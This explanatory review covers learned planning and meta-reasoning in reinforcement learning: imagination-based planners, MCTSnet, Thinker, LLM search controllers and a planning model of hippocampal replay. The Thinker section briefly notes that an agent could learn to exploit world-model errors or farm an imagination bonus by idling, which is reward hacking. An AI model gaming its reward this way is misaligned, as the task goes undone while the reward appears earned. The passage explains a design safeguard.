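Every imagined action starts from the same place when there is only one burst to fire, but with several bursts the starting point can be chosen. Pascanu and colleagues added this choice in their Imagination-based Planner, which has the same parts as the 2017 metacontroller but a single world model. Before each external action, its meta-controller decides whether to act or to imagine. The researchers compared three strategies for choosing the starting point.

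- One-step: every imagined action starts from the real current state, so the planner compares alternatives for its next move and looks no further.
- Chain: every imagined action starts where the last one ended, so the planner follows a single path into the future.
- Tree: the meta-controller picks the starting point, so the planner can follow one path for a while and then try another.

In principle, the tree planner could return to any state it had imagined since its last real action. In the experiments, Pascanu and colleagues let it only act, imagine from the real state, or imagine from the latest imagined state. They presumed this would be easier to train because the number of options stays the same as the tree grows.

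The restriction wastes steps when two routes overlap. Suppose they share their first three moves and then separate. After imagining four moves along one route, the restricted planner must return to the start and imagine four more to check the other. An unrestricted planner could return to the fork and imagine just one more.

Pascanu and colleagues tested the planner on a harder version of the spaceship task, always with five planets. The ship could fire up to three times and drifted for 11 steps after each burst. Strong bursts used fuel that added to the task loss. The noise in each burst also grew with its strength, so gentle bursts added less to the loss and were easier to predict. As in the earlier system, the penalty for computation was used only to train the meta-controller. The proposer and the memory were trained on fuel use and the ship's final distance from the mothership.

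When imagining carried no penalty, the one-step planner's task loss fell as the limit on imagined actions rose, whether the ship could fire once, twice or three times. With three bursts, the planner often used the first two to reach open space, presumably to get away from the planets' gravity, and the last to head for the mothership. The agents that couldn't imagine had also used the world model during training, to compute gradients, so the gain came from using the model when choosing actions.

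In another test, the planner could fire the spaceship's thrusters three times and imagine up to two actions before each burst, for a maximum of six imagined actions. It averaged fewer than six even when the penalty for imagining was low, which Pascanu and colleagues attribute to a small entropy bonus like the one in the earlier system. As the penalty rose, the average fell smoothly to zero and the task loss increased. These results support the claim that the planner learned to give up some accuracy when the penalty was high. That claim is more modest than the one in DeepMind's (2017) announcement, which said that adding the "manager" let the agent solve tasks more efficiently and with fewer steps.

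The tree planner did best, followed by the chain planner and then the one-step planner. This ranking held at two fuel penalties, and the tree's advantage grew with the number of imagination steps allowed. However, these runs used an unusual penalty for imagination, which was zero before the first burst and rose by 0.5 after each one. This encouraged the planner to work out the whole journey at the start. The one-step planner can't do that because it never looks past the next burst, so its disadvantage might be smaller if the penalty stayed constant.

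### The maze experiments

Pascanu and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with small mazes, where the planner had a perfect world model. Each maze had several possible goals, and one of them was active in each episode. The basic policy was a table with one set of action values per maze, regardless of which goal was active. Without imagination, the best the agent could do was walk to the nearest possible goal. With imagination, it could find the active goal by imagining moves before it took any.

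In the simplest version, with a single maze, the agent trained on three goal positions and could also find a new fourth one if it had enough imagination steps. This shows the value of imagination but not of a meta-controller, because a fixed rule chose where to search.

The learned meta-controller became useful when there were several mazes. A maze with two possible goals required looking several moves ahead, which the one-step strategy couldn't do. One with four goals required going back to check another candidate, which the chain strategy couldn't do within its few steps. The restricted tree planner could switch between the two approaches, and its average reward was roughly 25% closer to the best possible than that of either fixed strategy. Pascanu and colleagues had made the choice easier to learn by matching the wall layouts to the number of goals, so the meta-controller could choose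 an approach based on the map.

On a larger, seven-by-seven grid, planning one move at a time worked less well. Results improved when each imagination step covered a fixed run of two or four moves. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that single moves make learning harder because they lengthen the sequences and delay the useful reward.

### How newer systems deal with the cost

Systems from 2026 use similar arrangements with much larger components. Many start with parts that already work, which avoids some of the difficulty of training everything at once.

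In *When and How Much to Imagine*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a meta-controller for questions about photographs, such as what would be visible after a turn to the left. The meta-controller, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, can skip imagination or plan up to six small camera movements. If it plans movements, a world model generates the views along the way. A separate model answers the question. The world model and the answering model stay frozen during training, so only the meta-controller learns from the amount of computation used.

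A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and each imagined movement subtracts 0.1. With GPT-4o answering, the system got 60.3% of questions right without imagination and 69.3% when it always imagined, which took 12.34 world-model calls per question. The trained meta-controller reached 77.3% with 3.03 calls per question. The test had only 150 questions, so small differences in accuracy would mean little, but the reduction in calls is large.

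The result depended on an extra penalty of 0.5 for skipping imagination and then getting the answer wrong. Without it, the meta-controller skipped too often and accuracy dropped to 62.67%. Yu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer after skipping would otherwise carry no penalty, while a wrong answer after imagining still carries the penalty for the movements.

The reward itself may have caused this behavior, which looks like the premature stopping that worried Hamrick and colleagues. A plan with three movements lowers the reward by 0.3, so without the penalty it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 30 percentage points. Always imagining raised accuracy by only 9 points, so skipping most of the time may have been close to the best policy for that reward, in which case more exploration wouldn't have fixed it. With the penalty, the same plan needs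 to add only 10 points if skipping would give the right answer 60% of the time, and any improvement is enough if skipping would be right 40% of the time.

Training also made the meta-controller use the world model more often, on 92% of questions compared with 64.7% for the same vision-language model before training. Its saving over always imagining came mainly from shorter, better-targeted plans, and only in small part from skipping imagination.

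In *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), the game keeps running while a frozen planner searches for a move. A meta-controller decides whether the search should last one, two, three or four frames, and a fast policy plays until the planner's move arrives. The method adds no separate penalty for computing, because a late move already loses points if the situation has changed.

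This meta-controller scored 10.3% more than the best fixed search time in Pac-Man, 65% more in a real-time version of Tetris and 10.9% more in Snake. The planner ran 32 simulations per frame whichever search time was chosen, so Muppidi and colleagues could attribute the gains to when it planned rather than how much it computed. In Pac-Man, the meta-controller chose the shortest search when a ghost was near and longer ones when the ghosts were far away. The spaceship controller imagined more in harder scenes, but the spaceship could wait while it planned, whereas Pac-Man's ghosts keep moving during the search. The method relies on a perfect simulator to predict what will happen during the delay.

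In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not keep the losses separate. Their language-model agent carries out tasks in text-based environments, including simulated households, and chooses how many steps to imagine before each action. To give it a reasonable start, they first labelled examples of expert behaviour with the number of steps that maximised the probability the agent gave to the expert's action, minus a penalty for each step. They then refined the agent with reinforcement learning, using another entropy bonus to keep the number of steps varied.

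The agent completed 88.57% of the household tasks, compared with 71.42% without the reinforcement-learning stage. That stage trained the agent's actions as well as its choice of how far to look ahead, so the difference can't all be due to better choices about looking ahead. Comparisons with fixed and random numbers of steps are more informative, and the learned choice did better than both with less computation. Success peaked at about three steps, and the world model's forecasts became less accurate the further ahead it looked.

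In the 2017 systems, the penalty for computation affected only the choice of when and how to imagine. Liu and colleagues also subtract it from the reward that trains the external actions. So an action can become more likely because it leads to a situation where the agent needs less imagination, even if the action doesn't otherwise help with the task.

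## Can a network learn how to search?

The 2017 meta-controllers had only a few options at each step, such as acting, imagining once more or picking a model. Tree search involves many more choices. Each simulation may pass through several known positions before it reaches a new one, so even 25 simulations require dozens or hundreds of choices about where to look. All of these choices serve one move, and it becomes clear only at the end whether that move was right. Guez and colleagues trained a network, MCTSnet, to make these choices.

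### Tree search with learned parts

For each position in the tree, MCTSnet replaces the usual visit counts and averages with a memory vector, a list of 128 numbers whose meaning depends on training. Unlike an average, which records only how good a branch looks, the vector can also store other facts about the position. Four networks produce and use these vectors, each replacing a hand-written or simpler part of the ordinary search.

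| Network | What it does | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns a new position into its first memory vector | The estimate of a leaf's value |
| Simulation policy | Turns a position's vector into a probability for each move | The UCT formula |
| Backup | Updates a position's vector from that of the position after it | The running average |
| Readout | Turns the root's vector into probabilities for the real move | Playing the most-visited move |

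Suppose the tree already contains the root A and a position B, which the player reaches from A by stepping left. The next simulation might go as follows.

1. The simulation policy takes A's vector and gives a probability for each move. The program draws "left", and the simulator returns B and any reward.
2. B is already in the tree, so the simulation policy takes B's vector. The program draws "up", which leads to a new position, C.
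3. The embedding network computes a memory vector for C.
4. The backup network updates B's vector using C's, and then A's using the new vector for B. Every other vector stays the same.

After the last simulation, the readout network uses A's vector to predict the move. The first simulation involves no choices, because the root is new and only needs a vector.

The backup network multiplies a correction by a learned number between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the old vector, so it can almost ignore a simulation that found nothing useful. Guez and colleagues also tried a plain network that computed the new vector from scratch. It did worse with 10 simulations and became numerically unstable with more than 25, probably because the repeated updates compounded.

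### The objective and its gradient

Guez and colleagues generated their training data by running ordinary tree search on 250,000 Sokoban levels, with about 2,000 simulations per move. This search solved 92% of the levels, and its moves served as the expert labels. For a position s with expert move a*, let z stand for all the random choices made during MCTSnet's own search. The loss is

ℓ(s, a*) = E_z[−log p(a* | s, z)]

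It is 0.22 if the network gives the expert's move a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if it gives 0.2. The average is over all the searches the network might run from that position. Its gradient has two terms:

∇ℓ = −E_z[∇log p(a* | s, z) + log p(a* | s, z)·∇log π(z | s)]

The term ∇log p treats the search tree as fixed. It uses ordinary gradients to train the embedding, backup and readout networks to make better predictions from the positions the search visited. The other term, REINFORCE with log p as the reward, trains the simulation policy to visit more useful positions. As in the 2017 systems, an entropy bonus keeps the choices from becoming fixed too early.

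### Dividing the credit among simulations

Guez and colleagues found a way to reward useful simulations more than wasted ones. The readout network can make a prediction after any simulation, so training can measure the loss ℓ_m that the search would have had if it had ended after simulation m. Setting ℓ_0 = 0, the final reward becomes a sum of improvements:

−ℓ_M = (ℓ_0 − ℓ_1) + (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2) + … + (ℓ_{M−1} − ℓ_M)

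All the intermediate losses cancel. Each improvement r_m = ℓ_{m−1} − ℓ_m can serve as an internal reward for simulation m. The choices in simulation m get credit for the improvements from that point on:

R_m = r_m + r_{m+1} + … + r_M = ℓ_{m−1} − ℓ_M

The loss before simulation m began, ℓ_{m−1}, therefore serves as the baseline. Guez and colleagues then discounted later improvements:

R_m^γ = r_m + γ·r_{m+1} + γ²·r_{m+2} + …

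Training makes the choices in simulation m more likely in proportion to R_m^γ. (The paper's final equation has the opposite sign, which would discourage helpful choices and contradicts its own earlier gradient, so it is presumably a slip.)

Take a search with four simulations, after which the expert's move has a probability of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 in turn.

| Simulation | Probability of expert's move | Credit with γ = 1 | Credit with γ = 0.5 | Credit with γ = 0 |
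|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Plain REINFORCE would give all three simulations −0.22, the logarithm of 0.8, even though the search went well. It would still work on average, because worse searches would get larger penalties, but the network would learn little from a single search.

Simulation 3 made the prediction worse, but with γ = 1 it still gets credit because simulation 4 more than made up for the loss. That is fair if simulation 3 opened the branch that simulation 4 explored, but not if the two were unrelated.

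Lower values of γ worked better in Sokoban, even though only γ = 1 matches the true objective. Guez and colleagues explain that the link between a simulation and much later improvements is hard to determine, so those improvements mostly add noise. Discounting reduces this noise but undervalues simulations whose benefits come later. A less noisy gradient estimate can train a network faster even if it is slightly biased. The advantage of lower values shrank late in training, when the other networks were changing less, but it didn't disappear.

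With γ = 0, each simulation gets credit only for its immediate improvement, which Guez and colleagues link to Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption. This does less harm here than in the problem with two hidden bits. In that problem, revealing the first bit never changes the choice, but it reduces the average uncertainty about which option is better from 0.81 bits to 0.50, and a reward based on log-probability reflects that reduction. Rewarding only immediate improvement can still miss simulations that are informative only in combination.

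### Results in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues trained MCTSnet on labelled positions but tested it by having it play whole levels, each a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes.

| Method, with 25 simulations per move | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search with a learned value network | about 30% |
| Ordinary search with learned value and policy networks | about 65% |
| MCTSnet | 84% |

The search with only a value network needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. The imagination-augmented agents of Weber and colleagues had solved 87% of levels, but they learned by playing and used about ten times as many steps of experience, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

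A large network might do well in Sokoban by learning to recognise good moves from the board, using the search only as extra layers. To test this, Guez and colleagues trained a version with a sham simulator, in which every move leaves the position unchanged and earns nothing. With 25 simulations, this version had as many weights as MCTSnet and could do as much computation, but its simulations gave it no information about the future. MCTSnet did better, so it was using information from the positions it simulated. More simulations also generally led to better results after fewer training steps.

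### How much comes from learning where to search

MCTSnet could beat ordinary search by choosing better simulations or by making better use of the simulations it runs. The main comparison changes both at once, so Guez and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the simulation policy while still training the other three networks.

A version that chose its simulated moves uniformly at random already performed reasonably well. A simple simulation policy trained with plain REINFORCE did better. The best version used the improved credit scheme and a richer policy that gives each move two scores. The first is computed from the memory vectors of the current position and the position the move leads to. The second is a prior from a small network that learned to imitate the expert's moves directly from the board.

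The researchers then removed the score based on memory, so only the prior, which was learned by imitation, determined where the search looked. This "distilled" policy needed the right amount of entropy regularisation to perform well, and even then it did not perform as well as the best version.

A network can learn search control by reinforcement, but the benefit in this experiment was modest. Much of MCTSnet's performance came from better statistics, which ordinary gradients can train, and imitation accounted for a good part of the rest. Guez and colleagues also credit the vectors for the advantage over ordinary search. The baselines fit this reading too, since adding a learned policy to ordinary search more than doubled the share of levels solved, even without the kind of learned control that REINFORCE provides.

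The experiment has other limits. Strong game programs often run thousands of simulations per move, and these results don't show whether the learned policy would keep its lead at that scale. The experiment also used a perfect simulator. The designers set the number of simulations, so MCTSnet has no stop action and no penalty for computation, and it searches as long in easy positions as in hard ones. Finally, its labels came from a search with 80 times as many simulations, so it learned to approximate a strong search with a small one, which is easier than discovering how to play well.

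Guez and colleagues suggest removing the need for labels by alternating search and learning. Muppidi and colleagues describe expert iteration, the standard form of this approach. A search produces better move probabilities than the network alone, the network learns to imitate those probabilities, and the next search uses the improved network.

### Learning when to stop the search

In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose when to stop searching, a choice MCTSnet does not make. They kept a standard search formula and trained networks to predict when further simulations would no longer matter. In full-size Go, with a limit of 6,400 simulations, more than 62% of positions needed only one simulation to settle on the best move, although the average was 692.

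Lan and colleagues call a search uncertain at a given point if its preferred move, then or later, is noticeably worse than the one the full search finally picks. They can label any point by running the search to the end, so the networks can be trained with supervised learning instead of REINFORCE. One network predicts uncertainty from the position before the search starts. Another runs at a few set points during the search and also uses statistics from the tree, including which moves have recently gained or lost support. Because a single bad move can lose a game, the program stops only when the predicted uncertainty is very low.

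Lan and colleagues tested this mainly on NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures. Against an opponent that always ran 6,400 simulations per move, the program won 46.5% of games while averaging 2,453. Ordinary search with 2,400 simulations won 34%. In another test, they raised the program's limit to 4,000 so that it could use simulations saved on easy positions for hard ones. It won about 61% of games against an opponent that used 1,600 simulations per move, while averaging slightly fewer. On a small Go board, three checks cut the average number of simulations by about 40%, with some loss in win rate.

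This is strong evidence that a learned stopping rule can save computation, though the rule is narrower than a meta-controller trained on reward. It learns to predict what the full search would choose, and the designers set thresholds by hand to balance speed against playing strength. The rule cannot learn for itself when saving computation justifies a slightly worse move.

Reducing search during play doesn't necessarily help during training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested adaptive search in a program that learns from its own games. In one attempt, part of the network predicted how much the results of a shorter search and a deep one would differ, and a controller assigned each position a search budget while keeping average use near a target. Repeated runs finished about 60 to 100 Elo points behind comparable runs without adaptive search, equivalent to scoring roughly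 36% to 41% against them. Almost 9% of positions received only an eighth of the usual search.

The predicted budgets improved agreement with the deep search's policy but weakened learning. This may be because self-play uses the search both to pick a move and to produce visit counts as a training target for the network. A search that is long enough to find the right move may still be too short to provide much information about the alternatives. The final version used a learned stopper that monitored the tree as it grew, instead of predicting difficulty in advance. It saved some search but didn't make training much faster.

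### Searching with a learned world model

Mittal, Kang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences*, removed the need for a perfect simulator. They train a world model together with the search that uses it, in a network called D-TSN. At each step, D-TSN picks one leaf of the tree and simulates every action from there. The probability of picking a leaf depends on the rewards predicted along the path to it plus its estimated value. The value and reward networks therefore also control the search, without a separate simulation policy. Mittal and colleagues train the choice of leaf with REINFORCE, using the same sum of improvements as MCTSnet but without the discount.

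In one test, a robot had to leave a central hall on a 20-by-20 grid and reach a destination outside. The training levels had two exits and the test levels had only one, so the route was often longer. D-TSN succeeded on 99.3% of the test levels, compared with 47.1% for a network without search and 86.9% for a similar search with a separately trained world model.

The difference in success rate between the two world models grew with more search. When Mittal and colleagues raised the number of search steps from 10 to 50, the success rate fell to 80.4% with the separate model and rose slightly, to 99.6%, with the jointly trained model. The separate model presumably did worse because the search reached more states where its predictions were wrong.

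They also removed parts of the training method one at a time.

| Version of D-TSN | Success with one exit |
|---|---|
| Complete | 99.3% |
| Without the sum of improvements | 98.5% |
| Without REINFORCE | 97.7% |
| Without the auxiliary losses | 91.1% |

The auxiliary losses, including those that keep the world model accurate, mattered much more than REINFORCE. On 16 video games, training with REINFORCE but without the sum of improvements scored slightly lower than training without REINFORCE, so REINFORCE may help only with that credit scheme.

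REINFORCE seems to matter even less when the world model is exact. Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With 128 search steps at test time, the model solved 92.4% of problems when trained with 16 steps and 89.3% when trained with one. A single step can only extend the root, so the one-step version had no search choices to reinforce, and almost all of its ability came from learning to recognise promising positions.

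It is also unclear how much of the search, if any, needs to be built in. *Differentiable Tree Search Network* (Mittal and Lee, 2024), an earlier paper on the same design, mentions a 2019 study led by Guez which suggested that recurrent networks can show some properties of planning without any search algorithm in their structure.

### Searching through a language model's partial answers

A tree search can also explore lines of reasoning. Each position in the tree is then a partial answer, and a language model writes the possible next steps. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes this search as a meta-level decision process. The state is the tree of partial answers, an action picks one or more of them to continue, and the search ends after a set number of steps. The policy for this process can be a hand-written search strategy or a learned controller.

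Li (2025), in *Policy Guided Tree Search for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, trained such a controller, a small network that takes the whole tree as input and chooses whether to write the next sentence of the current answer, try an alternative to the latest sentence, go back several sentences, or stop. Unlike MCTSnet, it is penalized for every action except stopping. Writing a sentence subtracts 0.1 from the reward, trying an alternative 0.2, and going back 0.5. The controller is rewarded for steps to which the language model assigns high probability and for the quality of the final answer. Li trained it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, on at most 1,000 problems per subject, and left the language model unchanged.

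An eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 had the following results on a set of competition mathematics problems. Length is the amount of text generated relative to a single answer.

| Method | Correct | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, step by step | 34.4% | 1 |
| Learned controller | 41.0% | 5.28 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, best answer | 43.8% | 16.25 |
| Four answers with a vote | 42.2% | about 4 |

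The controller came close to tree search with a third of the text. But writing four separate answers and taking the most common one did slightly better still and should require less text than the controller, so this result doesn't show that learned search is the best use of computation. On AQUA, a set of algebra word problems, the controller did better, with 60.6% right compared with 55.1% for a vote among eight answers. On graduate-level science questions it got only 18.7%, compared with 34.3% for tree search, which Li attributes to the difficulty and variety of the questions and the small amount of training data.

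Li also prompted the language model to choose the search actions, without training it to do so. It got 55.5% on AQUA, about five percentage points below the learned controller. Both used the same language model to write the answers, so this is fairly direct evidence that training improved control of the search. However, the controller also received information from the tree in a more convenient form.

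### A proof that reward can teach search

In all of these experiments, the search algorithm was at least partly built in. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn a search algorithm from reward. The transformer moves through a hidden tree in which one leaf is the goal. At each step it can go down to a child or back up to the parent. Its input is only a record of where it has been, what it has tried, and whether each position was a dead end. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward.

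Yang and colleagues showed that training leads a transformer to use depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before returning to try the next. The transformer has two attention heads, parts that pick out relevant items from its history. One tracks which branches it has already tried from the current position, and the other detects dead ends and triggers a step back. On trees one level deep, the transformer learns to leave a failed leaf and try another, and on trees two levels deep, it learns to leave a whole branch once every leaf there has failed. With these skills, it can search trees deeper than those it was trained on.

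If some branches are more likely to contain the goal, discounting the reward makes the transformer search those first, which gives the shortest search on average. Without a discount, a slow success earns the same reward as a fast one, so training doesn't favor any particular order. The discount in effect penalizes computation here, whereas in MCTSnet it reduced noise in training.

The proof depends on a favourable setting. Yang and colleagues fixed most of the attention weights at zero and chose the order of the training trees. An episode also ends as soon as the transformer repeats a move from the same position, so the environment penalises one of the main mistakes a search can make. Under these conditions, the transformer still needs neither examples of good search nor labels for individual steps.

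## What happens when thinking and acting share one policy?

In the 2017 systems, a meta-controller chose the computations, a separate proposer chose the external actions, and each learned from its own loss. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) uses a single reinforcement learner for both. It makes a learned world model part of the environment, so the agent takes imagined moves in much the same way as real ones. The idea draws on a hypothesis from neuroscience that the brain plans by directing actions at an internal model of the world.

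### How Thinker works

Chung and colleagues divide a game such as Sokoban into stages of 20 steps. The first 19 steps are imagined and the last is real.

1. The world model starts from the real board, which is the root of a search tree.
2. The agent outputs a move and a yes-or-no choice to reset. The world model predicts the board after the move. If the agent chose to reset, its next imagined move starts from the real board again, and otherwise it continues from the predicted one.
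3. This repeats until the agent has taken 19 imagined steps. The program forces a reset at a depth of five moves, because a learned model may be inaccurate further ahead.
4. The agent outputs one more move, and the program carries it out in the real game.

With these options, the agent can in principle carry out Monte Carlo tree search and many other known methods, or it can ignore the model. Thinker doesn't need gradients through its world model. The earlier Imagination-based Planner, which also mixed imagined and real actions, used such gradients to learn what to imagine, an approach that mainly suits continuous actions.

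An input made of all the predicted boards would be too large to learn from easily, so the program condenses the tree into fewer than 100 numbers. These describe the root and the current position, giving the predicted reward and value of each and the probabilities that a "base policy" assigns to the moves there. The base policy is a network that learns to imitate the agent's real moves, so it is a fast copy of the agent that doesn't plan. The summary also includes how often the agent has tried each possible next move in this tree, and the average and highest predicted returns that followed.

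The world model learns from real play at the same time. Chung and colleagues trained it to predict the features of a frame that matter for choosing moves. When they scored its predictions pixel by pixel instead, its images of the game Breakout looked good but lacked the ball.

### Only real moves earn reward

Imagined steps give no reward, and real steps give the game's usual reward. If the game's discount is γ, each of the 20 steps in a stage has a discount of γ^(1/20), so the discount over a whole stage is γ. In Sokoban, γ is 0.97, or about 0.9985 per step. An agent that maximises its return in the extended game therefore also maximises its return in the original game.

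Training still makes an imagined move, such as a push, more likely if higher real rewards tend to follow it. Solving a level in imagination earns the agent nothing unless it helps solve the real level. If imagined successes earned reward, the agent could learn to look for situations where the world model wrongly predicts success.

Chung and colleagues tried a bonus for imagining better plans. An agent could collect it indefinitely by doing nothing in the real game and imagining something good each time. To prevent this, they never used the bonus to train real moves, and they reduced it to zero over the course of training. The bonus sped up early learning only slightly, so the real rewards were enough.

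### Results in Sokoban and Atari

After 50 million frames of real play, Thinker solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, while the same learning algorithm without the wrapper solved 56.7%. Both agents had the same amount of experience, but Thinker used more computation. On the same workstation, Thinker trained for about seven days and the plain algorithm for one, so the plain algorithm could have played about seven times as much in Thinker's training time. A recurrent network with no separate world model had also reached 93% after 50 million frames.

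On 57 Atari games, the median score was 261% of a human player's with Thinker and 102% without it. The base policy, which acts without planning, scored 160%. This suggests that planning both improved the moves at the time and gave the base policy better examples to imitate. But other methods without Thinker's wrapper had higher medians, including one at 431%. Chung and colleagues also ran most of the games only once.

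The gains were very uneven. In the shooting game Chopper Command, the score rose from about 1,000 to 844,000, perhaps because the agent could predict the paths of fast objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score fell from 7,118 to 4,206. Chung and colleagues point out that characters in some games move slowly, so a single action changes little and a five-step plan looks only a very short way ahead.

### What the agent learned to do with its imagination

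Monte Carlo tree search returns to the root whenever it reaches a new position, but the trained agent usually continued along a line until it hit the depth limit or the line went badly. It was very likely to reset, for example, after imagining a push that left a box permanently stuck. Its plans were therefore deep and narrow. The highest predicted return was a better guide to its real move than the visit count, which tree search normally relies on.

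Using the same world model, Monte Carlo tree search needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent's performance with a 20-step stage. It is less clear which part of the agent's behavior accounts for this. Given the same number of steps, the agent found only slightly more of the rare plans that greatly improve on the base policy than a search using the standard formula did. Much of the advantage may come from how the agent uses what it finds, as it did for MCTSnet.

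Longer planning helped up to a point. An agent trained with 20-step stages solved significantly more levels when it could plan during testing, even at the end of training. When Chung and colleagues used the same stage length for training and testing, ten steps worked as well as 20. With no imagined steps, the agent did worse than the plain algorithm. Chung and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the value estimates in the summary and neglected the board. Randomly hiding the summary a fifth of the time fixed the problem.

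They then removed parts of the system to find out what learning to plan requires.

| Change | Result in Sokoban |
|---|---|
| No hints | Slower learning, slightly lower final score |
| No memory in the agent's network | No notable loss |
| No hints and no memory | Did not learn to plan |
| No base policy or value estimates | Did not learn |
| Random imagined moves | Much lower score |

The agent needs some record of its earlier simulations, whether the program supplies it or the network remembers it. It also needs an estimate of how good a position is, since five moves rarely finish a level. So the agent learned to plan using statistics that its designers chose, which are much like those of ordinary tree search. The last row is stronger evidence for learned search control than anything in the MCTSnet experiments, where random simulations still worked reasonably well.

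The program can draw every board the agent imagines, so a person can watch a plan form before the agent acts on it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) suggests that such plans should reveal more about an agent's next moves than plans hidden in a network's activations.

### Letting the amount of thinking vary

Thinker can't vary how long it plans. It takes 19 imagined steps before every real move, even when only one move is sensible. Chung and colleagues list this as a limitation.

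*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a later system that takes a similar approach but varies how much it thinks. A single model with 14 billion parameters proposes a move, generates an image of the result, and then reasons about the image in words. It first learned from worked examples on easy puzzles. After training on Sokoban levels with two boxes, it solved 40% of levels with four boxes while seeing the real board only once every five moves. The same model trained to output moves without images solved 2%. When blank pictures replaced the generated images, Agima's success rate fell to 1%, so it was using what the images showed.

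A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded only success at the task. The worked examples had always compared complete plans, but after this stage the model imagined one plan first and tried another only if it predicted that the first would fail. It also explored more alternatives at points where a wrong move could make the level unsolvable. The reward did not penalise imagining, so it isn't obvious why the model would skip the second plan. It may do so because longer chains of reasoning give it more chances to make a mistake.

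### When thinking costs only time

A person who stops at a junction to think loses time they could have spent walking. In the model from *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), this lost time is the only disadvantage of thinking.

Their task takes place on a four-by-four grid with walls and a hidden goal. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it earns a reward and jumps to a random square. It can then return to the goal to earn more. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has new walls and a new goal.

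The agent is a recurrent network that can either move one square in a maze, which takes 400 milliseconds, or simulate a path of up to eight moves, which takes 120 milliseconds. The simulation uses the agent's learned predictions of where each move leads and where the goal is. The network then receives the list of simulated moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal. Because the network already has the wall locations, a simulation adds computation but no new information about the maze.

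A simulation takes as long as 0.3 of a move, so it is worthwhile if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 moves on average. In the January 2023 preprint, Jensen and colleagues reported that the trained agent earned 7.54 rewards per episode, or about 0.38 per second, so a 120-millisecond simulation gives up roughly 0.045 of a reward. Nobody had to choose this number. It is an opportunity cost, the value of what the agent could have done instead, so an agent that earns rewards half as fast gives up half as much when it pauses.

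Jensen and colleagues trained five agents in a maze for eight million episodes each, using a policy gradient with a baseline. The agents draw their imagined moves from the same probabilities as their real ones, and training never directly rewards a simulation for being informative. They learn only when to simulate and how to respond to the result. Thinker's network, by contrast, has separate output layers for imagined and real moves, so it can learn to imagine a move it would be unlikely to make.

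After training, they simulated on about 30% of their steps, which comes to roughly a ninth of their time.

| Simulations | Rewards per episode |
|---|---|
| When the agent chooses | 7.54 |
| The same number at random times | 6.75 |
| None | 6.54 |

Simulating at random times produced only about a fifth of the benefit, so most of it depended on good timing. The comparison with agents that were prevented from simulating probably overstates the benefit, because those agents had trained with simulation available and lost it only in the test. An agent trained without simulation might have learned to choose better actions without it.

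In another test, Jensen and colleagues forced the agents to run a set number of simulations after first finding the goal. The route back became shorter with each extra simulation, up to at least 15. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers blocked the simulation results from reaching the network, so the extra processing steps alone don't explain the improvement. The agent became more likely to take the first move of an imagined path if that path reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't.

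The agents simulated most often early in training and acted without simulating more often as they improved. Smaller networks often simulated more than larger ones. Jensen and colleagues infer that simulation makes up for limited experience and capacity. Untrained agents may also simulate more because they earn little reward and so lose little by pausing.

### Comparison with people and rats

Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the maze game online for a bonus. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by measuring response times in episodes that displayed the best route, then allowing for that delay in the other episodes. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move from a new square. The agents simulated more in the same situations, though their training used no human data.

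Across individual moves, a person's thinking time correlated weakly with the agent's probability of simulating, at 0.186. Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance to the goal, at 0.272, and controlling for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.070. The model gives a reason why people think longer in some situations, but it predicts only a small part of the variation in thinking time from move to move.

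The comparison with rats concerns the content of the simulations. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, are active when the rat is in particular places. While the rat stands still, these cells sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path, a pattern neuroscientists call replay. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from three rats that had to keep returning to a home location in a maze with changing walls.

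The replays avoided walls and passed through the home location more often than chance. The rat's next move matched the first step of the replay 62% of the time if the replay reached home, and 40% if it didn't. This difference was not significant on trials where the rat didn't know where the next reward would be. When a rat had several replays in a row, the later ones were more likely to reach home.

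This pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show that replay changes a rat's decision. The rat may already have chosen its route, and the replay may only reflect that choice. The researchers could compare a successful and an unsuccessful simulation from exactly the same internal state in the agents, but they can't do this in a living animal. Other studies cited in the preprint have found replays that don't resemble what the animal does next. The model can explain these too, since a failed simulation makes the agent avoid the path it imagined, but the theory is harder to refute if it fits both kinds of replay.

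The rat data also provide little evidence about the time lost to thinking. The experiment imposed a delay of 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward became available, so the rats could plan without postponing the reward, and their waiting times did not depend on the distance to the goal.

### Choosing between reflex and planning

Jensen and colleagues' agent improves a single policy by running simulations with it. *When to Plan*, by Adam Labiosa and Josiah Hanna, instead trains a separate meta-controller to switch between a reactive policy and a planner. The reactive policy had learned to imitate a planner on half of the practice tasks and could fail badly on the rest. The planner searches with a perfect world model and works on every task.

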